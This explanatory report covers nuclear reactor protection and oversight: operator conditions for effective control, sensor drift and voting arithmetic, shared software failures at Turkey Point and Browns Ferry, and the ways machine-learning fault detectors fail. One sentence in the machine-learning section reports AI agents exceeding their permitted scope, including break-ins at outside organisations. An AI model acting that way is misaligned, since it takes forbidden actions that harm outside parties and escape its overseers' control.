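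The 40% figure is also easy to misread. If a pump fails to start automatically and the operator then fails to start it by hand, a risk study may count this as operator error, even though a plant with no operator would have done no better. Knowing whether people make a plant safer requires separating their failures to correct existing faults from the harm they add, such as switching off a working pump.

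Passive cooling reduces the need for human action. WENRA accepts passive means as an alternative to automation for starting safety functions. In a plant such as the AP1000, operators have few urgent decisions to make in the first three days, and giving them more ways to intervene would increase the risk that they interfere with the cooling. But valves may still have to open before the cooling water can flow, and after the first three days someone has to provide more water or another way to remove the heat. This leaves people with mostly slow work, which they do better than urgent work.

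The last objection is that the automation should sometimes check the person instead. ONR's principles already require this to some extent. Operators should be able to start a safety function, but not to cancel a correct safety action. During the first 30 minutes, they should be unable to disable or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it.

Adelard describes automatic monitors for AI that engineers could also use to check people. An interlock might keep cooling valves within safe positions, and engineers might test a planned series of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the real plant, before anyone carries it out. Bainbridge advised normally basing such checks on the effects of an action rather than the order of the steps, because operators may have a good reason to reach a safe result by an unusual route.

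A machine that can overrule a person may misread a situation that no one anticipated and block the one action that would help. WENRA therefore says that a protection system must not prevent operators from taking correct actions, and ONR says that operators must not cancel the system's correct actions. Neither rule establishes in advance whether the operators or the system will be correct in an unforeseen accident.

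### Four conditions and a 20-second alarm

Whether a final check is real or only nominal depends on the situation of the person who performs it. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what to do
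- self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly

On one account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. This is a definition and does not measure how well people perform. The three conditions come in degrees, and by design the definition sets no threshold for any of them. It connects to Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, because a person in that position gets the blame while lacking at least one of the three.

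Suppose an alarm reports that the reactor should have tripped but has not, and the operator has 20 seconds before the damage is irreversible.

An operator's causal power depends on the task. If the rods take 3.5 seconds to fall, as in the EPR, an operator who trips the reactor by hand has about 16 seconds to notice the alarm, decide and reach the switch. An operator who has to start a pump that needs power from a diesel generator has less than 10 seconds, because the generator may take 10 seconds to start. If the switch sends its command through the computer that has just failed, the operator has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to make a difference.

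Epistemic access is the hardest condition to meet. Twenty seconds is far shorter than ONR's 30 minutes and leaves no time to compare instruments or talk to a colleague. It may still be enough if the alarm has one clear meaning and one correct response. ONR's example is a crane driver, whom a safety analysis might credit with reacting in less than 30 minutes. The driver is already concentrating on the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. A reactor operator with a clear alarm and a trip switch is in a similar position, but may have been attending to something else.

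People may keep their self-control even when they react very quickly. Sterz and colleagues count someone who instinctively hits a stop button to save a colleague as being in control, though they concede that others might call this a reflex and not a decision. An exhausted operator at the end of a night shift might lack that self-control. Long, uneventful shifts are also a risk. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that monitoring jobs can become monotonous and detached from the work people trained for.

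Most operators want to prevent an accident, but they also know what an unnecessary shutdown costs. When a plant relies on operators to act early, ONR tells inspectors to look for training that prepares operators for this pressure. Knowing they may have to explain a decision can make people more careful, but according to Sterz and colleagues it can also discourage them from overriding a machine when they should.

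Given the consequences compared earlier, a suspicion is enough to justify starting a trip, but blocking one requires near certainty, which an operator can hardly reach in 20 seconds. The same person with the same alarm could therefore be an effective check when asked to start a trip but an ineffective one when asked to block it. Blaming the operator for a wrong decision about blocking a trip would create a moral crumple zone, because the operator was able to block it but had no way of knowing whether to do so.

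## How instruments and programmed software fail

A crew can only correct failures it notices, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. Traditional instruments mostly fail one at a time, and a faulty one usually gives a reading that differs from its neighbours'. Programmed software has no parts that wear out, but copies of the same program can fail together.

### How an instrument goes wrong

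A typical pressure sensor contains a thin metal diaphragm that bends as the pressure changes and electronics that turn the bending into an electric current. A narrow tube called the sensing line connects the sensor to the pipe.

Drift is a slow change in the reading while the true value stays the same. As its electronics age, a sensor might come to show 154 bar when the pressure is 155. A sensor sticks when its reading stays the same while the pressure changes, for example because dirt has blocked the sensing line. Noise is rapid fluctuation in the reading, often from electrical interference, that can briefly push it past a limit. Engineers can reduce noise by averaging readings over a short time, but this delays the response to a real change. When a sensor breaks outright, its output often goes to the top or bottom of its range, which engineers call failing high or failing low.

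Whether it is more dangerous for a sensor to fail high or low depends on the trip it serves. A sensor for a low-pressure trip signals an unnecessary trip if it fails low, but can't signal a trip at all if it fails high. The opposite holds for a high-pressure trip, so a sensor that serves both has no safe direction of failure.

In August 2007 a sensing line came loose from a flow sensor at Browns Ferry 1, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama. According to preliminary findings in an NRC event notice (2007), the sensor gave a false low reading for the flow of water through the core, and the reactor tripped. In this type of reactor, the power level that causes a trip falls as the flow falls, so a false low flow reading can cause a trip at normal power.

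Some failures are obvious. Many sensors send 4 milliamps for the bottom of their range and 20 for the top, so a current of zero means a broken wire. A sensor that drifts or sticks is harder to spot because its reading stays plausible.

### Comparing channels and leaving a margin

Channels that measure the same quantity should agree. If three of them show 155.1, 154.9 and 155.0 bar and the fourth shows 151.8, the fourth is probably wrong. Operators at US plants typically make this comparison every 12 hours, and a computer can make it continuously. With only two channels, operators can tell from a difference that one is wrong, but not which one.

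A stuck pressure sensor can pass a comparison with the other three for months, because its reading agrees with theirs as long as the plant runs steadily. The fault shows only when the pressure changes or when a technician applies a known pressure to the sensor. Comparison also fails if all four sensors drift the same way, which can happen if they are the same model or if technicians calibrated them all against the same faulty gauge.

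Engineers allow for drift in the trip setting itself. Suppose the safety analysis assumes that a low-pressure trip comes at 125 bar at the latest. A sensor that reads slightly too high would trip the reactor too late if the setting were exactly 125, so the setting has to be higher. Suppose also that the sensor may be wrong by 1 bar when new, may drift by 1.5 bar between calibrations, and feeds a switch with an error of up to 0.5 bar. Independent errors are unlikely to reach their maximum together in the same direction, so engineers usually combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

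√(1² + 1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.9 bar

Engineers would then set the trip at about 127 bar. They add in full any error that always shifts the reading in the same direction, such as the effect of an accident's heat on the electronics.

If a technician finds that a channel has drifted by more than the 1.5 bar margin, engineers have to check whether it could still have tripped the reactor in time. A bigger margin would cover more drift but bring the trip setting closer to normal operating pressure, where a minor disturbance might shut the plant down.

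### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working when the plant needs it, so p = 0.001. This number and the others in the calculation are illustrative. A channel would have this chance of not working if it suffered a hidden failure once in 125 years and technicians tested it every three months. Each failure would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average, which is a thousandth of 125 years.

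Two-out-of-four voting works as long as two channels work, so it fails only when three or four fail. Exactly three can fail in four different ways, and all four can fail in only one. If the channels fail independently, the chance of missing a needed trip is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.000000004, or 4 in a billion.

The same method gives the chance of a spurious trip. The table assumes each channel also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling for a trip when none is needed.

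| Channels that must call for a trip | Chance of missing a needed trip | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in a trillion | 4 in 1,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 in a billion | 6 in a million |
| 3 of 4 | 6 in a million | 4 in a billion |
| 2 of 3 | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

Requiring two of four channels to signal a trip makes a missed trip very unlikely and keeps spurious trips rare. It also lets technicians take a channel out of service while the plant runs. Two of the remaining three must then signal a trip, and the chance of a missed trip rises to 3 in a million. If the technicians instead leave the channel they are testing tripped, a single false signal from any of the other three shuts the plant down.

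### Failures that all channels share

The result of 4 in a billion holds only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that 5% of channel failures come from a cause that disables all four. The chance of losing the trip this way is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 5 in 100,000, which is about 12,500 times the chance of losing it through independent failures. A fifth channel would reduce the chance from independent failures to about 5 in a trillion but would not change the chance from shared causes. With four channels, the two chances would be equal only if shared causes accounted for 0.0004% of channel failures instead of 5%.

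The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its redundant copies. Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, used it for the hardware in a trial risk study of a digital safety system because they had few records of shared failures. They warned that the method can overstate the risk because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy, when it may disable only two or three.

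Shared failures predate software. According to NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to check their designs for such failures. NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* describes one in conventional instruments. Part of the power supply to a plant's control instruments failed, making some readings falsely high and others falsely low. In response, the controllers cut the feedwater to both steam generators almost to zero and opened the turbine valves slightly. The reactor coolant could no longer shed its heat, its pressure rose to 2,300 pounds per square inch (159 bar), and the reactor tripped.

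### Why identical code fails together

A pump can fail after ten years even if it was sound when installed, but when an unchanged program fails after ten years, the defect was there from the start and no earlier input had triggered it. For software, the probability of failure on demand (the chance that a system does not act when required) therefore measures how often the plant will produce an input that the program handles wrongly.

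Redundancy gives little protection against a software defect when all four divisions run the same program. Given the same readings, they make the same error, and voting between them does not catch it. In practice, the readings differ slightly and the computers' clocks may not be in step, so a defect that depends on exact timing may not affect all four. Rolland and Schneider did not rely on these differences and assumed that a software failure would disable the whole system.

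The NRC tells its reviewers to look for common-cause failures wherever divisions have the same requirements or design, run copies of the same software, or depend on each other in ways nobody has identified. Such failures can prevent a protective action or cause a spurious actuation. The NRC also accepts that engineers cannot fully test most digital systems, except for a few relatively simple ones. A program that reads four pressures, each with 1,000 possible values, has a trillion possible input combinations. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 32 years, without accounting for the order in which the readings arrive.

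Operating records may undercount software failures. Rolland and Schneider point out that restarting a computer often cures a software failure, so staff may never log it as one. Replacing a circuit board may also restart the system, and staff then log the failure as a fault in the board.

### A self-test that blocked the real signal

Turkey Point, a Florida plant with two pressurised water reactors, had a software defect of this kind in all four of its load sequencers. The sequencers switch on emergency pumps one after another to avoid overloading the diesel generators. Each reactor has two sequencers, one per train. The owner, Florida Power & Light (FPL), installed versions that run on programmable controllers in 1991. NRC's *Part 21 Report* (1995) contains FPL's account of what went wrong.

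The sequencers tested themselves in a cycle of 16 steps, each about an hour long. If a real emergency signal arrived during a test, the test was supposed to stop and let the pumps start. In five of the steps this went wrong:

1. The test fed a simulated emergency signal into the logic and blocked the output, so that no pump would start.
2. A real signal arrived at least 15 seconds into the step, and the simulated signal cleared as intended.
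3. The block should have cleared too, but a latch in the logic held it on, and the real signal now kept that latch in place.
4. The pumps did not start.

Each sequencer was unable to respond properly for about five hours out of every sixteen. FPL calculated a 25% chance that a sequencer would fail to respond to an emergency signal from its own reactor. The chance that both of a reactor's sequencers would fail was also 25% if they ran their tests in step, and about 6% if their timing was unrelated. Both figures are very high for equipment of this kind. The defect had no effect, however, if the plant had also lost its connection to the grid.

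The designer of the logic and the independent verifier both overlooked how the self-test could interact with the blocking function. The validation tests did not try a real signal during every step of the self-test. Consultants FPL hired afterwards thought the plan had relied almost completely on testing, and that more analysis of the design would have improved the chances of finding the flaw.

The plant had a warning earlier in 1994, when emergency equipment at unit 3 started by mistake and one pump didn't respond. Staff could not reproduce the failure and put it down to an intermittent fault. The defect came to light on 3 November 1994, when a unit 3 pump failed to start during a test at unit 4, which was shut down for refuelling. This time staff traced the problem through the program, and they could then reproduce the earlier failure at will. NRC inspectors found that the plant had also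 taken too narrow a view of a warning about a sequencer test problem at another plant. They cited the inadequate review and testing of the 1991 change as an apparent violation.

No accident had required the sequencers in the meantime. FPL estimated that the defect had raised the yearly chance of core damage by about 2 in a million, or 3%. This estimate assumes that operators would start the pumps by hand. FPL had six crews try this on the simulator, and in the runs where grid power remained, they took between 1 minute 5 seconds and 3 minutes 15 seconds. A Westinghouse analysis found that operators would have about four minutes after the largest pipe break.

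That margin is thin, and the crews may well have known what to expect, since the runs took place two days after the discovery. In training sessions the previous summer, crews had taken four to five minutes to get all the required equipment running after a complete sequencer failure.

As an immediate remedy, FPL switched off the self-test, which was meant to reveal faults but had created the most serious one. The sequencers could work without it.

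### How many tests would be enough

The review at Turkey Point found a second error, of a kind that testing can easily miss. A pump that sprays water into the containment building might not start automatically if a signal of high pressure in the building arrived within a particular 60-millisecond window. FPL put the chance of hitting this window at 1 in 2,000, assuming that the signal could come at any moment in a two-minute period. At those odds, someone testing the system at random times would need about 9,200 attempts for a 99% chance of hitting the window at least once. Engineers found a third error, with a half-second window, seven months after the first, while checking the software changes meant to correct the other two.

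The figure of 9,200 comes from a general formula. If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure probability is no higher than p, with confidence C, this chance must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence |
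|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 460,500 |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million |

Confidence of 99% means that a system less reliable than claimed would have had a 99% chance of failing at least one test. Running 46,050 tests at ten minutes each takes about 320 days. A plant with one real demand a year would take 46,050 years to provide the same evidence.

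The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the demands a real plant would make and that the testers notice every wrong answer. If the program fails once, the team will normally correct it. This produces a new program with no test record, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

Two papers from 1993 examined the limits of such evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as flight controls, where designers may want less than one failure in a billion hours. Observing a billion hours of operation takes about 114,000 years, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also rejected two apparent shortcuts. The first, extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix defects, still requires far too much testing at such low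 rates. The second, combining several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities, works only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much future success to expect from a system when only its past successes are known. For a system that acts only on demand, the calculation can start by treating every probability of failure per demand from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes without a failure, the chance of m more is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A system that has passed 46,050 tests therefore has only about an even chance of passing the next 46,050. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a careful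 development process or a mathematical proof about the code. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence useful but too weak to support claims far beyond what testing could show.

Neither paper rules out software in a reactor's protection system. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands is far more modest than a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and a determined owner can test for it.

### Sizewell B and diverse backups

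The owner of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on England's east coast that began operating in 1995, claimed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 for its computer-based primary protection system. The system has four divisions and about 100,000 lines of code. Besides testing it, the owner had analysts examine the code with mathematical tools, which can find errors that have not shown up in testing.

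The plant also has a secondary protection system, built from magnetic logic elements and containing no software, that can trip the reactor for many faults. If the computers failed once in 10,000 demands and such a backup independently failed once in 1,000, both would fail together once in 10 million demands. No one could demonstrate a failure rate that low by testing the computers alone, which is a strong argument for using diverse systems.

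Multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems is valid only if they fail independently, and using different equipment doesn't guarantee that. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each through a million tests. The programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because different programmers had mishandled the same difficult inputs. A backup without software avoids coding errors, but it can be built to the same wrong requirement as the main system, such as a limit set by engineers who misunderstood an accident.

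An operator with separate controls can also serve as a diverse backup if the US conditions on time and equipment described earlier are met. At Turkey Point, the manual controls would have worked throughout because the defect affected only the sequencers' automatic start.

### Failures that spread through shared equipment

Some engineers, including Ken Scarola of the consultancy Nuclear Automation Engineering, think regulators worry too much about faulty code. In comments on a draft of the US guidance, he argued that a random fault in hardware that several functions share, such as a processor or a network, is much more likely than a design defect to disable them all. The NRC staff agreed in *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* that such faults can cause common-cause failures, but left them to other guidance.

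Designers must expect random hardware faults during a plant's life, so they have to analyse them with cautious assumptions. The NRC regards a hidden design defect that disables several divisions as less likely, and allows designers to analyse it with realistic assumptions. Scarola was concerned that a document devoted to such defects would draw attention away from random hardware faults.

An event at Browns Ferry 3 shows why shared equipment matters. On 19 August 2006, both pumps that drive water through the reactor core stopped. This can leave a boiling-water reactor with too much power for its flow, which may make the core unstable. The operators tripped the reactor manually, as plant procedures required. NRC (2007) told Congress that the reactor had been at 40% power and that the pumps were not safety equipment.

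NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) reports that the controllers of both pumps and of a water-purification system had stopped responding. All of them were on the same plant network. Every device on such a network has to spend some time reading each broadcast message, even one meant for another device, and too many messages can make it lock up. Staff tested the pump controllers and confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to do this. They never determined where the traffic came from. The purification controller may have flooded the network, although its manufacturer thought it more likely that the excess traffic had made it fail too. The owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor and later installed firewalls to limit the traffic.

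Having two pumps did not help, because both controllers depended on the same network. The same can happen across layers of protection. The NRC's draft *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2020) lists four layers of instrumentation: normal control, reactor trip, emergency equipment, and the displays and manual controls that operators use. If a network or processor serves more than one of these layers, a single fault in it can disable them together.

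*Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), a *Washington Post* article, traced a 48-hour shutdown of Hatch 2 in Georgia to a software update. An engineer had installed it on one computer on the plant's business network, outside its control systems. This explanation relies on the newspaper, because the plant's own notice, in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), listed the cause as still under investigation.

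According to the notice, the reactor lost its supply of feedwater on 7 March 2008 and tripped automatically when the water level had fallen to 8 cm above the instrument's zero point. The level kept falling, and at 89 cm below zero two emergency systems started to inject water. The lowest level was about 152 cm below zero, still more than two metres above the fuel. The flow from one of the injection systems then began to swing up and down. Operators switched that system to manual control, and the flow steadied.

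## How machine-learning models fail differently

A machine-learning model runs as software, so a coding defect like the one at Turkey Point can disable it too. The trained part can also fail in ways programmed software does not, because its behaviour comes from data. Adelard, in its report for Britain's nuclear regulator, mostly considers models that stop learning before they enter service. It concludes that developers cannot currently show such models to be as reliable as conventional software.

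### No complete specification

A program that should trip the reactor when the pressure falls to 128 bar is wrong if it does nothing at 127. Engineers tend to use a machine-learning model where they can't write such a rule, for example to recognise the early signs of a leak. They can state the aim but can't list the correct output for every combination of readings, so in practice the training examples become the specification.

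When training examples serve as a model's specification, any gap in the examples is a gap in the specification. Suppose engineers want a detector for all leaks but have examples only from full-power operation. The data then specify a detector for leaks at full power, and no document records the difference. Adelard points out that engineers can't list every way such a model might fail, because nobody has fully defined correct behaviour. It also questions whether a trained model can have a "fault", and uses "error" for any behaviour that departs from what the designers intended.

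The problem grows when developers give a program a goal and let it choose the steps. The program may achieve the stated goal in a way they did not foresee and would not have allowed. Unlike instruments, AI agents can exceed their permitted scope, and in 2026 AI developers reported several cases of this, including break-ins at outside organisations.

### Errors that nobody can trace

Staff at Turkey Point traced a pump's failure through the program to one latch in the logic. Errors in a trained model cannot be traced this way. Most recent AI models are neural networks, which multiply and add their inputs using thousands or millions of numbers set by the training algorithm. A wrong output results from many of these numbers together, and usually no single one is faulty. Investigators may therefore establish that the model missed a leak, but not why, or which other leaks it would miss.

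Testing also reveals less about a neural network than about conventional software. Someone testing a program that trips at 128 bar concentrates on pressures just above and below the limit, because they can see from the code that it treats all higher pressures alike. Nobody can read a neural network that way. Adelard reports that AI algorithms can have defects far from any boundary where a tester would expect them, so testers can infer little from two correct results about how the model handles the inputs in between.

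Bye (2026) argues in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that engineers can to some extent treat machine-learning algorithms like other deterministic software, because the same input gives the same output. An input that causes an error will cause it every time, so the failures are systematic in principle. But nobody can describe the set of inputs that cause errors, so engineers estimate an error rate from a sample, as they would for a part that fails at random.

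Such a rate depends heavily on the sample. Suppose a leak detector is wrong on 1 in 1,000 inputs in steady operation and on 1 in 5 during rapid changes. If rapid changes make up 1% of the test data, the measured error rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

In an accident, every input may come from a rapid change, and the model's error rate is then 1 in 5. Errors also come in runs, because a model that misclassifies a certain plant state will probably keep doing so for as long as the plant stays in that state. Ten checks in a row are therefore not ten independent chances to get it right.

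Bye writes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. A 6% error rate is about 60,000 times higher.

Closing that gap by testing would take a lot of work, since even a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands needs about 46,000 tests. Adelard notes that for many AI tasks, a person has to define or review the correct answer to each test. At one minute per answer, that would take about 770 hours, and the results would apply only to the version of the model tested.

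### Wrong outputs that look right

A current of zero from a pressure sensor reveals a broken wire, but a model that wrongly classifies the plant as normal produces the same output as one that is right. In Adelard's medical terms, an unwanted behaviour of the AI is a "pathology" and an observable sign of it is a "symptom". Some pathologies have no symptoms because the wrong output is too plausible to stand out.

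A machine-learning model can fail by relying on an irrelevant feature of its training data. Adelard's example is a model meant to find abnormalities in medical scans. If most of the positive examples came from one hospital, the model might learn to detect that hospital's name in the image. It would still do well in testing if the test images came from the same collection, as they often do. Real leaks are rare in nuclear plants, so developers might train a leak detector on simulated ones. If the simulator produced smoother readings than real sensors do, the detector could learn to associate smooth readings with leaks and miss a real leak with noisy readings.

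Large language models can also generate fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. A model that only sorts readings into categories can't do this, but it can be consistently biased towards the wrong category.

Some errors are easier to see. A model can be so sensitive to noise that it jumps back and forth between two outputs while the plant is steady. An operator would probably notice this but might not know which one was correct.

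### Data drift

In data drift, the model stays the same while its inputs move away from the data it was trained on. The cause may be a worn sensor, a replacement pump with slightly different characteristics or a new way of running the plant.

Suppose engineers train a model on readings from October to March, when the river that cools the plant is between 4 and 12°C. By July the river has reached 22°C, and the plant's temperatures and flows relate to each other differently. The model is now less accurate, even though no part has broken and no code has changed. A rule that trips the reactor at 128 bar works the same way in both seasons.

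Training on a full year of data would help, but according to Adelard, covering a wider range of conditions may make a model less accurate at first, though more resilient to change. The frequency of each condition also matters, because training usually gives more weight to situations that occur often in the data. Plant faults and failed sensors are rare in real operating records, so a model may perform worst when they occur, which is when it is most needed. Developers can add extra examples of faults, but this makes the data less typical of everyday operation.

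### Why retraining changes more than the error

When programmers correct a line of code, they can trace which functions use it and test those functions again. The correction may still introduce a new fault, but they know where to look first. A neural network uses largely the same numbers for every input, so changing them to correct one error can alter its output for any other input.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 990 of 1,000 test cases. Engineers add data about the ten errors and retrain it. The new version corrects eight of the errors but fails in five cases that the old version got right. Its score rises to 993, but an operator who had learned when to distrust the old version has to relearn this for the new one.

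Adelard expects a complete revalidation after any change to the data, the model or the training process, because even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a significantly different model. A change elsewhere in the plant, such as a new type of sensor, may mean that the old training and test data no longer apply. If a model continues to learn in service, its behaviour may change at any time after testing. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict such changes precisely, and would limit such models to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable.

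| | Traditional instrument | Programmed software | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of failure | A part ages, sticks or breaks | A mistake in the specification or the code | Gaps or errors in the training data, or conditions unlike those data |
| Redundant copies | Mostly fail one at a time, unless they share a cause such as a bad calibration | Identical copies share every defect | Identical copies share every error, and separately trained copies may share many |
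| Visibility to an operator | Often visible as a difference from other channels | Often hidden until a particular input arrives | Often hidden even while it is happening, because the output is plausible |
| Value of testing | Shows whether the part works now | Covers the tested cases, and reading the code supports conclusions about others | Shows how often the model is right on data like the test data |
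| Repair | Recalibrate or replace the part | Correct the code and retest the functions it affects | Change the data or the training, retrain, and repeat all the tests |

Voting between four copies of one model gives as little protection as voting between four copies of one program. Developers can make the copies differ by training each on a different part of the data or by presenting the data in a different order. Adelard calls the effect of this unpredictable, and each version would need its own tests. Varying the training would also not protect against a wrong label in data that all the versions share, or a requirement that everyone had misunderstood.

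### A drifting sensor and an unfamiliar plant state

An anomaly detector flags readings that depart from normal operation. Many detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuild the readings from those numbers. A network trained on normal data usually rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the difference between a reading and its rebuilt value exceeds a limit.

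Published results for such detectors can look very good. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), a study of the SAFARI-1 research reactor, cites a detector by Sun and colleagues that had an F1 score of 100% on clean nuclear plant data and 94.58% after they added noise. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies that the detector finds. If both shares were 94.58%, about 1 alarm in 18 would be false and about 1 anomaly in 18 would go undetected.

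The faults used in tests may also differ from real ones. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained on about 50,000 seconds (14 hours) of normal reactor operation. The researchers tested it on 300 seconds of recordings to which they had added artificial drift and spikes. A pressure sensor that drifts by 1.5 bar in 18 months moves by about a hundred-thousandth of a bar in 300 seconds, so a test of that length cannot reproduce drift at its real speed.

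The following case uses invented numbers. A detector monitors 20 readings, including four pressure channels, and raises an alarm when a pressure reading differs from its reconstructed value by more than 1 bar. The true pressure is steady at 155 bar. One channel starts to drift upwards by 0.1 bar a month, which would delay a low-pressure trip.

For months the operator sees nothing unusual. If the rebuilt value stays at 155 bar, the alarm comes after ten months and identifies the drifting channel. The operator sees that this channel reads 156 bar while the other three read 155, and calls a technician. The detector has worked, because the drift is still within the 1.5 bar that the trip setting allowed for in the earlier example.

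But the faulty reading is also one of the network's inputs, so the rebuilt value may partly drift with it. If the rebuilt value follows 40% of the drift, the difference between the two grows by only 0.06 bar a month. The alarm then comes after almost 17 months, when the channel is 1.7 bar off and outside its margin.

Retraining can hide the drift completely. If engineers retrain the detector every three months on recent readings they believe are normal, each new version treats the drift so far as normal. The difference never exceeds 0.3 bar, so the alarm never sounds and the operator sees the same display as with a healthy sensor. The ordinary comparison between channels would still expose the drift, which is a good reason to keep making it.

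Suppose the plant runs at 60% power with one feedwater pump out for repair. The plant's rules allow this state, but it never occurred while engineers collected the training data. What the operator sees depends on how well the network happens to rebuild the unfamiliar readings.

An autoencoder fault detector rebuilds sensor readings and raises an alarm when the rebuilt values differ too much from the real ones. If it rebuilds them badly, a dozen readings can show alarms although every sensor works. An operator who checks several and finds nothing wrong may start to ignore the detector, even after a real leak begins. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) found a related problem in aircraft engines that ran under several sets of conditions. Differences between those conditions remained the main source of error even after the researchers had corrected for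 them. The paper proposes raising an alarm only when the difference stays above the limit for five time windows in a row. This suppresses brief false alarms from a sensor glitch or a sudden change in load, but not those that persist because the plant is in an unfamiliar state, which can last for weeks.

If the network accurately reconstructs readings unlike its training data, it may also accurately reconstruct the readings from a small leak. The operator then sees no alarm and no sign that the detector is working outside its training data. An operator affected by automation bias would take the absence of an alarm as confirmation that nothing is wrong.

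Some systems name a likely cause by choosing from a list of known faults. A simple classifier assigns every input to one of its categories, however little the input resembles the training data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies overconfident predictions on such inputs as a critical problem for reliable AI. During a leak unlike any in the classifier's training data, the operator might see "feedwater sensor fault, 97%" and send a technician to a sensor that works.

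### RegLab #1 and the limits of explanation

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, organised an exercise on a detector of this kind. Its RegLab project brings regulators, plant operators and developers together to work through a new technology early in its development. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) gives the project's dates as March 2025 to September 2027.

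About 30 people attended a workshop in Toronto in October 2025 as part of the first round, RegLab #1. According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, they considered a hypothetical AI system that would monitor real-time data from many sensors and identify departures from expected behaviour. The system was meant to detect faults early, help staff manage changing risks and schedule maintenance by risk. It was also meant to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits, which would make a missed anomaly more serious.

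Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in the project examined a mock safety case. They concluded that explainability alone is insufficient for applications with high safety implications, which still need defence in depth. They still wanted explanations, in the form of quantified reasons that an auditor could check. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists data as the other main challenge. Participants asked for representative, high-quality data, since quantity alone is not enough.

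RegLab #1 used a hypothetical case, so its conclusion is specialist judgement, not a measurement. The invented plant above supports that judgement. An explanation of an alarm might list the readings that contributed most to it. For the drifting sensor, that list would direct the operator to the right channel. At 60% power, the list could describe the calculation accurately without showing that the training data contained nothing similar. If the detector misses a leak, it raises no alarm, so the operator gets no explanation.

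Specialists disagree about how much explanations could improve. Bye doubts that anyone can explain the inner workings of a machine-learning system, but thinks developers might be able to explain the reasons for its conclusions. Adelard is more sceptical, because a model fitted to data has no underlying model of the plant on which to base meaningful reasons. People can follow some simpler models, such as decision trees, which reach a result through a series of questions about the input, but these may be less effective at the task.

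A fluent explanation can also mislead its reader. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) describes the illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He is mainly concerned with reviewers of safety evidence, but an operator could make the same mistake. Bloomfield also cites a warning from US government bodies that owners often can't verify the software they depend on, so poor understanding of a system is not unique to AI.

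The RegLab participants suggested checking AI output against fixed rules or a physics model. For a leak, this could be a water balance. If a system should hold a constant amount of water, and pumps add 10 kilograms a second while measured outflows remove 9.5, half a kilogram a second is missing. This check works at 60% power and at full power, because water is conserved at both. It needs accurate flow meters and can't find a leak smaller than their combined error. A trained detector might find a smaller one, so the two methods could complement each other.

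### Three monitors and where they break down

Participants also suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor that could help set these boundaries, but sees serious limits in each.

An environment monitor checks whether a model's inputs are within the range where the model should work. This is easy for a single pressure or temperature. But at 60% power, each reading might be within its usual range even though the combination is new. If engineers divided five readings into ten bands each, there would be 100,000 combinations. A record of 50,000 seconds, with one set of readings per second, could cover at most half of them. Many of the others are physically impossible, but engineers would need a good model of the plant to work out which.

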